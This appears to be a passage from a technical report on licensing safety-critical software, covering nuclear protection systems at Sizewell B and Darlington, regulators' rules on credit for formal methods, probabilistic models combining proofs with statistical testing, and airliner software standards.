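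Lawford and Wassyng support formal verification and had an incentive to claim that it could replace tests, but they insist that nobody should promote it as a way to reduce testing, because the proof is about a model while tests examine the real system. They think it can make testing cheaper, since engineers can generate test cases from the tables and use the formal model as the test oracle. Wassyng worked on the original Darlington verification, and he and his colleagues base their favourable verdict on the method's long use, without counting the faults it found.

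### Sizewell B: what the regulator asked for

In June 1989 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would extend Defence Standard 00-55 to the reactors planned at Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, the minister replied that the standard was still in development and described the planned protection. A computerised primary system would deal with all faults, and a secondary system without computers would back it up only for the "less unlikely" ones, so the reactor would depend on the computer alone for the rarest faults.

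The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), which licensed British reactors, had a "special case procedure" for equipment whose safety nobody could justify in the traditional way. The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations' *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997) explains that software fell under this procedure because no analysis could predict that a software-based system would meet its reliability target. The operator, Nuclear Electric, therefore had to offer several kinds of evidence. A minister summarised them in 1991, in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, as "excellence of production, independent design assessment, and a comprehensive testing" programme. Hansard (1992) records that by December 1992 work to show that the software met the NII's requirements was well advanced, but that compliance with international standards was only one part of the assessment.

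British practice now divides these demands into two parts. Production excellence concerns how well the supplier developed the software, and independent confidence building measures are further tests and analyses by people independent of the supplier. For software in the top safety class, these measures must include static analysis (examining a program without running it), according to *EDF Assesses Nuclear Plant Software Safety with Formal Methods Using Polyspace* from MathWorks, which sells a tool for this analysis.

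The Sizewell B developers wrote most of the protection software in PL/M-86, under coding rules that banned error-prone practices. For the independent assessment, analysts applied MALPAS, a set of static analysis tools, to the code. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes this work, which, as the title indicates, was done after the code was written. Such tools could handle only part of a programming language, so analysts often had to translate the program first. The Advisory Committee warned that translation takes a long time and can introduce errors into the analysis. The tools were also designed for programs that do one thing at a time, and adapting them to even simple concurrent programs took great effort.

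MALPAS examined the source code, but the reactor runs machine instructions stored in memory chips, so the analysis relied on the compiler being correct. Ward cites work by two Nuclear Electric engineers, Pavey and Winsborrow, who set out to demonstrate that the contents of the chips were equivalent to the source code. This check addressed one gap that more static analysis of the source could not have addressed.

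The dynamic tests addressed other gaps. The NII wanted tests of the complete hardware and software, using signals that followed realistic paths through the conditions the plant might experience. Each test took about five minutes, so the 4,600 failure-free tests needed to support a pfd of 10⁻³ with 99% confidence would take about 16 days of continuous running, and the 46,000 needed for 10⁻⁴ more than five months.

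Specialists disagreed about how much such tests could establish. The Advisory Committee's study group, chaired by Bev Littlewood, thought that testing might justify a claim of about 10⁻⁴, at considerable expense. In an appendix to the same report, the NII said that no dynamic demonstration of numerical reliability was yet proven enough to be definitive, and it relied mainly on qualitative evidence. The difficulty was in the testing rather than the arithmetic, and the study group itself stressed how hard it was to simulate faults in realistic proportions and to judge every result correctly.

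### Which figure the regulator accepted

Sizewell B's safety analysis needed a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³ from the computerised primary system and 10⁻⁴ from the hard-wired secondary system. In 1991 the NII had judged that it could accept claims down to about 10⁻⁴ for software that fully met the special case procedure. Any shortfall against the procedure would have put even that figure in question. The NII also judged that no practicable demonstration could support a claim of 10⁻⁵. Formal methods might have helped, but at the time they lacked "industrial strength".

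The NII was prepared to accept a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴ at best, and the plant relied on only 10⁻³. The margin was deliberate. In a sensitivity analysis, engineers vary the assumed pfd to find the worst value at which the risk from the whole plant is still tolerable. The NII wanted the evidence to aim for a lower pfd than that, to allow for uncertainty in the evidence. This is a sensible way to use a proof when nobody knows how much it improves the pfd, because the regulator does not have to decide whether the improvement is a factor of two or of five.

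The simple hard-wired system had to meet a stricter reliability figure than the computer, despite the analysis of the computer's code. The study group thought that only extreme simplicity could give confidence that a backup was free of some kinds of design fault. The primary system's four channels ran identical software, so they gave no protection against a programming mistake.

The claim limit also affects what a manufacturer gains from a proof. At Sizewell B, the operator had to supply static analysis, among other things, to be allowed a claim near the limit. The analysis could not take the claim past the limit or replace dynamic tests. British law added another reason to do it, because an operator must keep reducing risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An operator that has already met its numerical target may therefore still have to pay for a proof.

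The approach was still in use in 2020, when the engineering firm Atkins won the contract to assess the protection software for Hinkley Point C with MALPAS before the operator loads any fuel. Atkins expected this to be the largest formal proof ever completed with MALPAS, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software at Hinkley Point* (2020).

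### The common position on credit for formal methods

European nuclear experts began comparing their countries' approaches to software in 1994 and published a first consensus in 2000. The current version is the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026). The task force's eleven members, including the successors of the AECB and the NII, are regulators and technical organisations from nine countries.

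The document is neither a standard nor a regulation. All the members agree on the requirements, which use "shall", and most of them support the practices marked with "should". Each chapter also has a section that explains the members' thinking on the issues involved but imposes no requirements.

Chapter 1.9 covers formal methods. If a licensee wants credit for using one, the safety demonstration has to consider the specific evidence the method produced and what that evidence contributes to the system's safety. Stating that the developers "used formal methods" is therefore not enough to get credit. Under this requirement, VIPER's sellers would have had to show which levels of the design their proofs connected.

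The chapter also requires the licensee to identify anything a formal specification leaves out and to specify it by other means. The task force's examples are non-functional requirements, resource use and time-critical events. The Verdi function that exhausted its stack memory shows why resource use is on the list. The clause requires the licensee only to document other limitations of the methods and tools. A licensee could therefore comply by recording that its theorem prover is unverified, although the regulator may well ask for more.

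Two further clauses make it harder to get credit for a new technique. One requires objective evidence that somebody has already used the method successfully on an application with comparable properties, which is a problem for anyone who wants to be the first to do so. The other requires that all the technical staff involved be able to understand the notation, which fits the experience at Darlington, where nuclear engineers could read the tables.

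The task force thinks that engineers can sometimes prove that software meets particular requirements, but not that the software as a whole is correct, because it may include an operating system and communication protocols. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on HARMONICS, a later European research project, describes a way to formally verify the complete software of a control system in the top safety class. The project tried this on a real case, but even such a proof covers only the specified properties.

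Under these rules, testing remains compulsory whatever the licensee has proved. Engineers have to run every software module, exercise every line of code and test the integrated system. They also have to combine different verification methods and justify the resulting coverage.

It might remove others. In discussing planning, the task force observes that licensees can save resources by showing that some of the usual evidence is unnecessary, for instance because sufficient alternative evidence already exists. Licensees have to agree a plan with the regulator at the start of the project, which is the natural time to propose such an exchange. The document also contains a few specific exchanges. Developers who change to a new version of the compiler have to retest the affected software unless they can demonstrate that the machine code is the same. If they cannot feasibly test a mechanism for handling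 errors such as division by zero, they have to show by other means that it works, and a proof could do this. In both cases the alternative evidence addresses the same question as the missing test.

There is no general list of tests that a given kind of proof may replace. *Extending the State of the Art for the use of Formal Methods* (O'Halloran, Moffat and colleagues, 2025) uses DO-333, which the aviation industry wrote for airliner software, to summarise the certification credit that its techniques might earn in a nuclear control system.

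### Claim limits, statistical tests and operating experience

Chapter 1.13 applies only where someone has set a numerical reliability target, and some countries use such targets more than others. In the 1990s, British regulators relied on probabilistic analysis much more than French regulators, who did not formally require it.

Where there is a target, the licensee must treat any claim better than 10⁻⁴ for a single software-based system with "extreme caution". The chapter does not prohibit such claims, but it names no evidence, including proof, that would make one acceptable. The task force also explicitly rules out getting around the limit by multiplying the failure probabilities of several systems as if they failed independently. By that argument, four systems that each fail once in ten demands would together reach 10⁻⁴.

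According to the chapter, demonstrating 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence takes about 50,000 tests without failure, a rounding up of the usual 46,000. The tests must be realistic and independent, with a reliable oracle, and somebody has to validate any simulator of plant faults that supplies the test data. Statistical testing is a recommended practice, "where practicable", so a licensee can propose to do without it. The task force acknowledges that reliability estimates usually come from expert judgement, based on operating experience and good engineering practice.

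Chapter 1.14 severely restricts the use of operating experience as evidence. The task force states that operating experience is never enough by itself to justify a safety system, or even a less critical one. This statement appears in the discussion of issues, but the binding clauses are nearly as strict. Licensees may claim only the kind of credit they would get from factory or site testing, and may not use a good operating record as evidence that the design is sound. The earlier installations must have had the same functions and pattern of inputs, and the data must match the hardware and software versions now in question.

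Shutdown systems pose another difficulty because they may operate for years without having to act. If ten identical systems each responded to one real demand a year for 20 years, they would accumulate 200 demands. Even if every response succeeded, that is less than 0.5% of the 46,000 demands that a claim of 10⁻⁴ requires. A control system that runs all the time gathers experience much faster, but that experience comes from doing a different job.

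### Compensating evidence has to match the gap

Chapter 1.15, on smart sensors and actuators, gives the fullest rules on making up for missing evidence. These instruments contain a small computer and are replacing conventional ones that manufacturers no longer make. A nuclear operator is a minor customer for most suppliers and often cannot see the design documents or the source code. The software can also be large. One sensor that the nuclear industry analysed had 16,000 lines of code for sensing and another 100,000 for communicating with other equipment.

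The licensee first compares the supplier's development process with a suitable safety standard and identifies the gaps. It then has to choose compensating activities based on what evidence is missing, which properties the plant needs from the sensor, and how the sensor could fail. It also has to show that each activity addresses a specific gap and provides the credit that the safety argument lacks. For example, if the supplier will not reveal how it tested the sensor's response to a flood of incoming messages, the gap could be addressed by a test that floods the sensor with messages, while a certificate for the supplier's quality management would not help much.

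The recommended practices apply the idea to source code, and attach numbers to it.

| Required pfd | What the licensee should do about source code |
|---|---|
| Worse than 10⁻² | It may not need access |
| 10⁻² | Analyse the code; if the supplier refuses access, carry out statistical testing, or use different makes of sensor together |
| 10⁻³ | Analyse the code and circuits rigorously, with no alternative listed |

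At 10⁻², the licensee must also show that it tried to get the code and that no conventional or already justified sensor is available. Testing is a realistic alternative at this level, because about 460 tests without a failure would support the figure with 99% confidence. Testing would still be feasible at 10⁻³, but the task force does not offer it as a substitute for analysis. It evidently wants both kinds of evidence for more demanding claims. At 10⁻², tests make up for a missing analysis, which is the reverse of what a manufacturer with a proof usually wants.

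The task force wrote these rules for sensors, but the same reasoning applies to a partial proof. If a proof leaves out timing, the licensee should measure or analyse timing. A second proof of the functions already covered would not fill that gap, and neither would thousands of tests that never put the system under a heavy load. Sizewell B's engineers had already taken this approach when they compared the contents of the memory chips with the source code.

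### Simple devices, AI and the American position

Some very simple devices can be tested completely. A logic circuit with 20 on-off inputs and no memory has about a million possible input combinations. An engineer can test them all, which is as good as a proof of the circuit's logic. If the circuit also remembers 20 bits, it has about a trillion combinations of input and internal state. Testing these at a million a second would take 13 days, and each further bit would double the time. Darlington's shutdown computer monitors 84 quantities and has far too many combinations to test them all.

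The task force's chapter on programmable logic devices, which are chips that engineers configure for a particular job, reflects this difference. It lists formal verification and coverage of all combinations of inputs and internal states among the techniques a licensee may use. It also says that simulation can reveal a defect but cannot assure that none exists, which is true unless the simulation covers every case. The chapter does not exempt these chips from the rules for software. Likewise, *Computer Based Safety Systems*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), tells ONR assessors to treat chips programmed in a hardware description language in the same way as software.

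The task force states that its positions "remain applicable" to artificial intelligence, including machine learning. In 1997 the British Advisory Committee had recommended against neural networks in high-integrity systems, because their behaviour can be unpredictable and nobody can readily validate their recommendations. The 2026 document does not advise against them, but its rules would be hard for a neural network to meet. Its definition of software includes all the data that determine a calculation, which would cover the network's learned weights. Engineers have to verify that constant values are correct, and nobody can say what the correct value of a single weight is. They also have to exercise every line of code, but a few test inputs may do that for a network and reveal very little about what it has learned. The task force does not explain how a licensee should deal with either problem.

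The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is not a member of the task force, though its staff have attended meetings since 2009 and commented on drafts. The NRC publishes the document as a technical reference for future changes to its own guidance but does not endorse it for regulatory use, so an American licensee cannot rely on it for approval. The latest American edition, *(Availability of) An International Report on Safety Critical Software for Nuclear Reactors* (Birla, 2026), appeared in May 2026 with two appendices for NRC staff. It reprints the 2022 revision, so it lacks the task force's 2026 changes to the chapters on formal methods and operating experience.

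## How much confidence a proof adds to a test campaign

The British Ministry of Defence proposed in Defence Standard 00-55 that suppliers offer both a proof and statistical tests, but it did not quantify their combined value. Researchers do this by measuring the confidence an argument gives an assessor, meaning the probability the assessor assigns to the claim being true. Doubt is the remaining probability, so 90% confidence leaves 10% doubt.

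Suppose tests alone would leave a regulator with 10% doubt that the infusion pump meets its target, and the proof alone would also leave 10%. If the doubts multiplied, the tests and proof together would leave 1%. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) define arguments as independent when their doubts multiply in this way, but they think real arguments are unlikely to be independent.

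About 4,600 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is no higher than 10⁻³, provided the tests are realistic and the oracle is right. An assessor who is only 99% sure of those conditions, and who assumes the worst if they don't hold, has about 2% doubt instead of 1%. More tests can never bring that doubt below 1%, because they depend on the same conditions. A proof depends on other conditions, such as a correct specification, so adding one as a second leg of evidence may reduce the doubt further.

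### One system with a proof leg and a testing leg

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) works out the probabilities for a single protection system. It uses a Bayesian belief network with six uncertain quantities, drawn as a diagram with arrows showing which depend on which.

| Variable | Meaning | Depends directly on |
|---|---|---|
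| Z | Whether the specification is correct | Nothing else in the model |
| S | The system's true pfd, which nobody knows | Z |
| O | Whether the test oracle is correct | Z |
| V | Whether the verification succeeds | S and Z |
| T | Whether the tests finish without a failure | S and O |
| C | Whether the assessor accepts the claim that S is below 10⁻³ | V and T |

The assessor can observe only V and T. Littlewood and Wright calculate the probability that the pfd is actually above 10⁻³ when the verification succeeds, no test fails and the assessor accepts the claim.

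Two of the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. One is that every system passes verification against a wrong specification, and the other is that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

A wrong specification can therefore undermine both the proof and the tests. Suppose the pump's specification sets an adult dose limit, but the ward treats children. The program stops at the adult limit, so the proof succeeds. The test engineers took the limit for their oracle from the same document, so the tests also pass, even when the pump gives a child an overdose.

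The size of this effect depends on how often the oracle has the same mistake as the specification. In one calculation, the assessor is 80% sure of the specification, the verification contains no errors, and 4,602 tests pass. The remaining doubt is 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, and 9.8% if it is always wrong in those cases.

In Littlewood and Wright's main example of a benefit from combining proof with testing, an assessor is 65% sure that the specification is correct and 50% sure that the oracle is. Either the proof or 4,602 tests alone would leave 12% doubt, but together they leave 4.5%. The paper's abstract rounds this to a third of the original 12%.

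This example is more favourable to a second leg than it appears. Littlewood and Wright expect a wrong specification to make a wrong oracle more likely, and they give the covariance between the two as 0.075. But the probabilities they list, from which their results follow, imply a covariance of −0.075, with the oracle wrong 62% of the time when the specification is right and only 29% of the time when the specification is wrong. Reversing the association and keeping everything else the same gives about 9% doubt for the two legs together, so the second leg removes roughly a quarter to a third of the doubt instead of nearly two thirds. In another of their examples, where the association is positive, adding the proof to the tests reduces doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%.

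### How a successful proof can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found a set of beliefs under which adding a successful proof to the test evidence lowers confidence in the system, even though the proof by itself would raise it.

| Evidence | Confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³ |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof only | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure only | 99.96% |
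| Both | 96.7% |

The assessor initially gives the specification only a 0.034% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, however, the oracle is almost certainly wrong too.

The tests then pass. The obvious explanation is that the system is reliable, but the tests would also pass if the oracle were faulty. Doubt about the oracle therefore rises slightly, and doubt about the specification rises with it, to 0.042%. These increases hardly matter yet, because the tests have ruled out nearly all the unreliable systems that a correct oracle would catch.

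When the proof then succeeds, the assessor's doubt that the specification is correct rises from 0.042% to 3.7%. This assessor thinks that even with a correct specification, only about one system in a hundred is free of faults, and that verification almost never passes a faulty one. A successful proof is therefore unlikely if the specification is correct but certain, by assumption, if it is wrong. The assessor also believes that a system built to a wrong specification will very probably miss its target, and the clean test record gives no reassurance if the oracle is wrong too.

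Without the tests, the same proof raises confidence because it rules out faulty systems built to a correct specification. Once the tests have ruled those out, the proof mainly adds suspicion that the specification is wrong.

Littlewood and Wright do not claim that real experts think like this, and they acknowledge that some of the beliefs look unrealistic, including the near-certainty about the specification. Their assumption that every system passes against a wrong specification may exaggerate the effect. The model also leaves out other evidence, such as the competence of the developers, and assumes that the tests are realistic. They say their results do little to show whether the problem would arise in a real assessment.

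They found no example of the reverse, in which adding clean tests to a helpful proof lowers confidence, and they suspect none exists in their model. But the tests may add almost nothing. In one example, 19,921 of them raise confidence only from 67.018% to 67.025%.

The numbers are contrived, but the mechanism is believable. IronFleet's build tool passed every program because it did not detect the prover's crash message, and an unexpectedly easy success would have been a good reason to check the tool. A regulator could ask the manufacturer to plant a few faults in the program and show that the proof fails and the test oracle reports an error for each one.

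### The probability that there are no faults

Littlewood and Wright's model needs twelve numbers, most of them from the assessor's beliefs. A simpler approach needs only the number of tests and the probability of perfection, θ, which is the assessor's probability that the software has no fault of a given class.

The idea helps with a problem at Sizewell B, described in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). The original requirement for the primary protection system was a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴, but specialists could not agree that the evidence supported it. At one stage they seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident in 10⁻⁴, they could treat 10⁻³ as if it were certain.

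Bishop and colleagues worked out when an assessor's belief in a stricter pfd claim justifies treating a weaker one as true. Let d be the probability that the pfd is not below y. In the worst case, software that meets the claim has a pfd of exactly y, and software that does not meet it fails on every demand. The expected pfd is then d + y − dy, which is never less than d. To treat 10⁻³ as true because of a belief in 10⁻⁴, an assessor would have to be 99.91% confident in 10⁻⁴.

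Failure-free tests improve this result quickly, but under these worst-case assumptions they can never bring the expected pfd below y. They can if the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find this judgement more natural. An engineer can reasonably say that a simple, formally verified program may have no faults, but would find it harder to justify saying that a complex program certainly has faults and yet has an extremely small pfd.

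Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show how to combine a test record with θ, the probability that the software has no fault of the class and so never fails in that way. Otherwise, it fails with some probability x on each demand. They prove that assigning all of the remaining probability, 1 − θ, to a single, suitably chosen x gives the most pessimistic prediction, so the assessor does not need to specify a full distribution for x.

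The probability of n demands without a failure is

θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ

Only the second term comes from faulty software. By Bayes' theorem, dividing that term by the total gives the probability that the software is faulty despite its clean record. Multiplying by x then gives the expected pfd:

(1 − θ)x(1 − x)ⁿ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)ⁿ]

The assessor does not know x, so the conservative bound is the largest value this expression can take. Suppose θ is 0.9 and n is 1,000. If x were 0.1, the software would almost certainly have failed during the tests, so this case adds almost nothing to the expected pfd. If x were one in a million, the software would probably have passed the tests even with faults, but those faults would rarely cause a failure. The worst value is between these, at about 0.001, and gives an expected pfd of about 4 × 10⁻⁵.

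When θ is close to 1, the bound is roughly (1 − θ)/(2.7θn), where n is the number of tests and 1 − θ is the doubt about perfection. Running ten times as many tests divides the bound by ten, and halving the doubt roughly halves the bound.

### Adding the faults that the proof does not cover

For the pump, θ might be the probability that the program has no fault that would prevent it from giving the order when the measured volume reaches the limit. That class of faults excludes sensor misreadings, compiler errors and a keypad registering a digit twice.

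Suppose the regulator has no particular opinion about these other failures, and before the tests considers every pfd from 0 to 1 equally likely. This is called a uniform prior. After n demands without a failure, the expected pfd is

∫x(1 − x)ⁿdx / ∫(1 − x)ⁿdx = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. For 1,000 tests, this is about 10⁻³. If the two classes of failure occur independently, and the regulator's beliefs about them are also independent, the same test record updates each belief separately. The expected pfd of the whole pump is then at most the sum.

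| θ for the covered faults | Covered faults, worst case | Uncovered faults | Total after 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.28 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.9 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.04 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.99 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.00 × 10⁻³ |

Faults the proof does not cover account for most of the total. At θ = 0.9, they contribute about 25 times as much as covered faults, and longer testing does not change this ratio because both contributions fall by the same factor as n grows. Increasing θ from 0.9 to 0.99 might take a second proof tool and months of review, yet it would lower the total by less than 4%.

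The true imbalance could be worse. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a uniform prior only looks cautious. It implies an expected pfd of one half before testing, but it puts much of the belief on high values that a few successful tests rule out, so confidence then grows too easily. If the regulator sees no chance that the uncovered faults are absent, θ is zero and the worst-case formula reduces to x, which could be anything, so the method gives no bound for those faults. To get down to 10⁻³ after 1,000 tests, the regulator would have to be about 12% confident that the sensor, keypad and everything else outside the proof had no faults.

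A manufacturer can use the same formulas to work out how many tests the proof could replace. With θ at 0.9, reducing the expected pfd to 10⁻⁴ takes about 400 demands for the covered faults and about 10,000 for the uncovered faults. The proof could therefore justify dropping most of the random tests that look only for covered faults. It could not justify making a campaign on the complete pump much shorter, because that campaign must still be long enough to test the parts outside the proof.

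### Long service, and where θ could come from

A probability of perfection, θ, is more useful for predicting a long period of service. Software with no faults of a given class never fails because of such faults, so θ is a lower limit on the probability of completing any number of demands without a failure of that kind. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a system that will face 10,000 demands in its life. Engineers relying on testing alone would have to show a pfd of about 10⁻⁵ to be 90% sure that the system will never have an accident. A θ of 0.9 gives the same assurance.

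If θ is 0.5 and a fleet of cars has run for a year without the failure in question, the worst-case probability of another year without it is above 80%, compared with 50% for an observer who starts with no opinion. If θ is 0.9, the worst-case probability is above 95%. These figures also apply only to the faults that θ covers.

A single failure of the kind the proof covers invalidates the argument, because the probability of perfection drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage. Engineers who see an unexpected failure in a supposedly perfect product would normally withdraw it and look for the cause, and a repaired program needs a new assessment anyway.

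Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for θ: the same organisation's record with similar products, and data on the percentage of faults a verification method catches, combined with an estimate of how many faults were present beforehand. Neither gives certainty, because an old product that has never failed may still contain a fault. They show that a strong belief in an extremely small pfd can replace a belief in perfection, but acknowledge that the necessary data are not widely available.

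### A tested channel beside one that may be perfect

A designer can also apply a proof to a simpler backup device. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) analysed this case in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, prompted by Sizewell B's pairing of a complex computer with a simple hard-wired system. In their system, either of two channels can shut down the reactor on its own. Channel A is complex and surely has faults, so its assessors estimate pA, its probability of failure on demand (pfd). Channel B is simple enough that it may have no faults, so they estimate pB, the probability that it is imperfect.

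The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume pessimistically that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B is imperfect does not depend on which demand arrives, so learning that A has failed on this demand does not change pB. Therefore

system pfd ≤ pA × pB

Littlewood and Rushby multiply the probability that one channel fails on a demand by the probability that the other channel is imperfect. Imperfection is a permanent property of a channel, so a hard demand does not make it more likely. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels would be wrong, because a demand hard enough to defeat one is more likely to defeat the other.

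The product is valid only if the channels share very little equipment, because a failure in a shared sensor or in the mechanism that joins them could make both fail. B's perfection must also mean that it never has a safety-critical failure, however long it runs. A valid proof is evidence for this but does not guarantee it, since the specification may be wrong. A partial proof that leaves out timing is weaker evidence, because a shutdown that comes too late is also a failure.

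Finally, the formula treats pA and pB as known, whereas assessors have only beliefs about them. If those beliefs are linked, the product of the two best estimates may be too low. A failure of A during testing, for example, might make assessors wonder whether the developers had misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C for the probability of a cause common to both:

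system pfd ≤ C + pA × pB

Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, based on the idea of claim limits, with 10⁻³ for pA and 10⁻² for pB. Adding C to the product of pA and pB gives 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of which comes from C. If assessors could justify 10⁻⁴ for both pA and pB, the product would be only 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵, and a better proof of B would make almost no difference. Littlewood and Rushby also admit that nobody has experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection, so they chose a cautious figure for pB.

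An incident in February 2005 shows how a common cause can defeat a separate monitor. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. Another device independently monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The underlying mistake was in the requirements for judging whether a fuel computer was healthy, so a proof that each component met its own requirements would not have helped.

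Later work relaxes some of the conditions. Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* addresses the assessors' uncertainty about pA and pB. One result, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts", does not require beliefs about pA and pB to be independent. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand…*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

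This suggests that the pump manufacturer would do better to add a small cut-off device with its own sensor and valve, and prove that instead of part of the main program. The proven cut-off would reduce the effect of faults throughout the main pump, including those in its keypad and compiler. But it could also stop the drug when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby count such needless activations as a separate risk, which every added channel increases unless it is perfect in this respect too.

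### Confidence in a whole assurance case

A real assurance case combines far more than two pieces of evidence. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) propose rules for working out confidence in a claim from confidence in what supports it. Under Assurance 2.0, their method for building and judging assurance cases, assessors first check that each claim follows logically from those supporting it and look for "defeaters", reasons the argument might be wrong. They estimate confidence only if the case passes these checks.

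The right calculation depends on how the supporting claims are related. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%.

| Relationship between the supporting claims | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two checks of the same claim, with independent doubts | Multiply the doubts | 99.5% |
| Two checks, with one removing no doubts that the other leaves | Take the higher confidence | 95% |
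| Claims about separate parts, equally important | Take the average | 92.5% |
| Claims that are all needed, each assessed given the ones before | Multiply the confidences | 85.5% |

A partial proof usually belongs in the third row, with each part weighted by its importance. If the proved program accounts for 30% of the concern about the pump, an assessor who is 99.9% confident in the program and 80% confident in the rest is 86% confident overall. Complete certainty about the program would barely change that figure.

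Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply the result by their confidence in any conditions the step depends on. In their example of two diverse checks, they are 90% confident that the checks are diverse enough, which reduces 99.5% to about 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little when this condition is doubtful. But 89.5% is less than the 95% that testing gave alone, and a test does not become weaker evidence because an analysis overlaps with it, so an assessor should keep at least the 95%.

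Graydon and Holloway showed that other methods for calculating confidence can give absurd results, such as high overall confidence in an argument with one very weak part. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in Assurance 2.0 the logical check would reject that argument before anyone calculated confidence. This is a good answer when a supporting claim is plainly unacceptable, but less so when it is merely doubtful. In one example, they average 99% confidence in the specification, 97% in the test results and 92% in the oracle to get 96% confidence that the software is correct. All three are necessary, so the product, 88%, seems a better estimate. They recognise that these claims depend on one another, and recommend a Bayesian belief network for such cases.

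### Do the numbers only restate expert judgement?

Another objection is that all these calculations begin with somebody's opinion. If an expert chooses θ = 0.9, the formula returns that opinion looking more precise. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the inputs are subjective and cite research in which practitioners doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number". They also give the example of the Challenger space shuttle, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates that did not reflect engineers' serious concerns.

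Bloomfield and Rushby defend numerical estimates by replying that words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Numbers make such disagreements visible and let assessors see which belief matters most. Bloomfield and Rushby demonstrate this with a network adapted from Littlewood and Wright's, using probabilities they say were "plucked from the air". An incorrect system in this network has a 33% chance of passing its tests, partly because the oracle is poor. Requiring the team to check, before testing begins, that the specification is testable reduces this to 13%. The exact figures mean nothing, but an engineer could reasonably conclude that the specification and oracle deserve attention before the team runs more tests.

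This argument is a good defence of using numbers to decide where to look for more evidence, but a weaker defence of using them to grant credit. A regulator who waives thousands of tests because θ is 0.9 needs reason to think that about nine in ten such programs have no faults of that class. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people estimate probabilities well mainly when they get regular feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts in critical software see few products and seldom learn a product's true pfd.

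Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed testing the theory by experiment. This is difficult because developers of safety-critical software expect no faults to emerge after construction, so researchers cannot judge a standard by counting the faults it removes. Until there are experimental data, a regulator can try a range of values for θ and see whether the decision changes. For the pump, raising θ from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the expected pfd after 1,000 tests only from 1.28 × 10⁻³ to 1.00 × 10⁻³, so evidence about the sensor, the keypad and the compiler would be more useful than an argument about the exact value of θ.

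## Airliner software: which tests a proof may replace

Aviation regulators ask the manufacturer to meet a list of verification objectives for software, rather than to estimate how likely the software is to be perfect or how often it will fail. Since 2011, a supplement to that list has specified which objectives a formal proof may satisfy in place of a review or a test.

The list is in DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA wrote with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognise it in matching guidance, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) and EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017). Both accept DO-178C as one way to show compliance. A manufacturer may propose another, but EASA must approve it for each product, and the software must be equally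 safe.

### Levels, objectives and coverage

DO-178C puts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, counted 66 objectives at level A in the previous edition, DO-178B.

Engineers start from the requirements for the whole aircraft system and write high-level requirements for the software, then refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. Programmers write the source code, and a compiler turns it into executable code. At each step, somebody checks the result against what it came from. Reviewers can check requirements and source code by reading them, but DO-178B relied on tests for the executable code. Engineers write these tests from both levels of requirements and include abnormal inputs as well as normal ones.

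Engineers then check the tests by measuring structural coverage, which is how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has selected it. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests here, one with both conditions true and two with only one of them true. If tests based on the requirements never reach some piece of code, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

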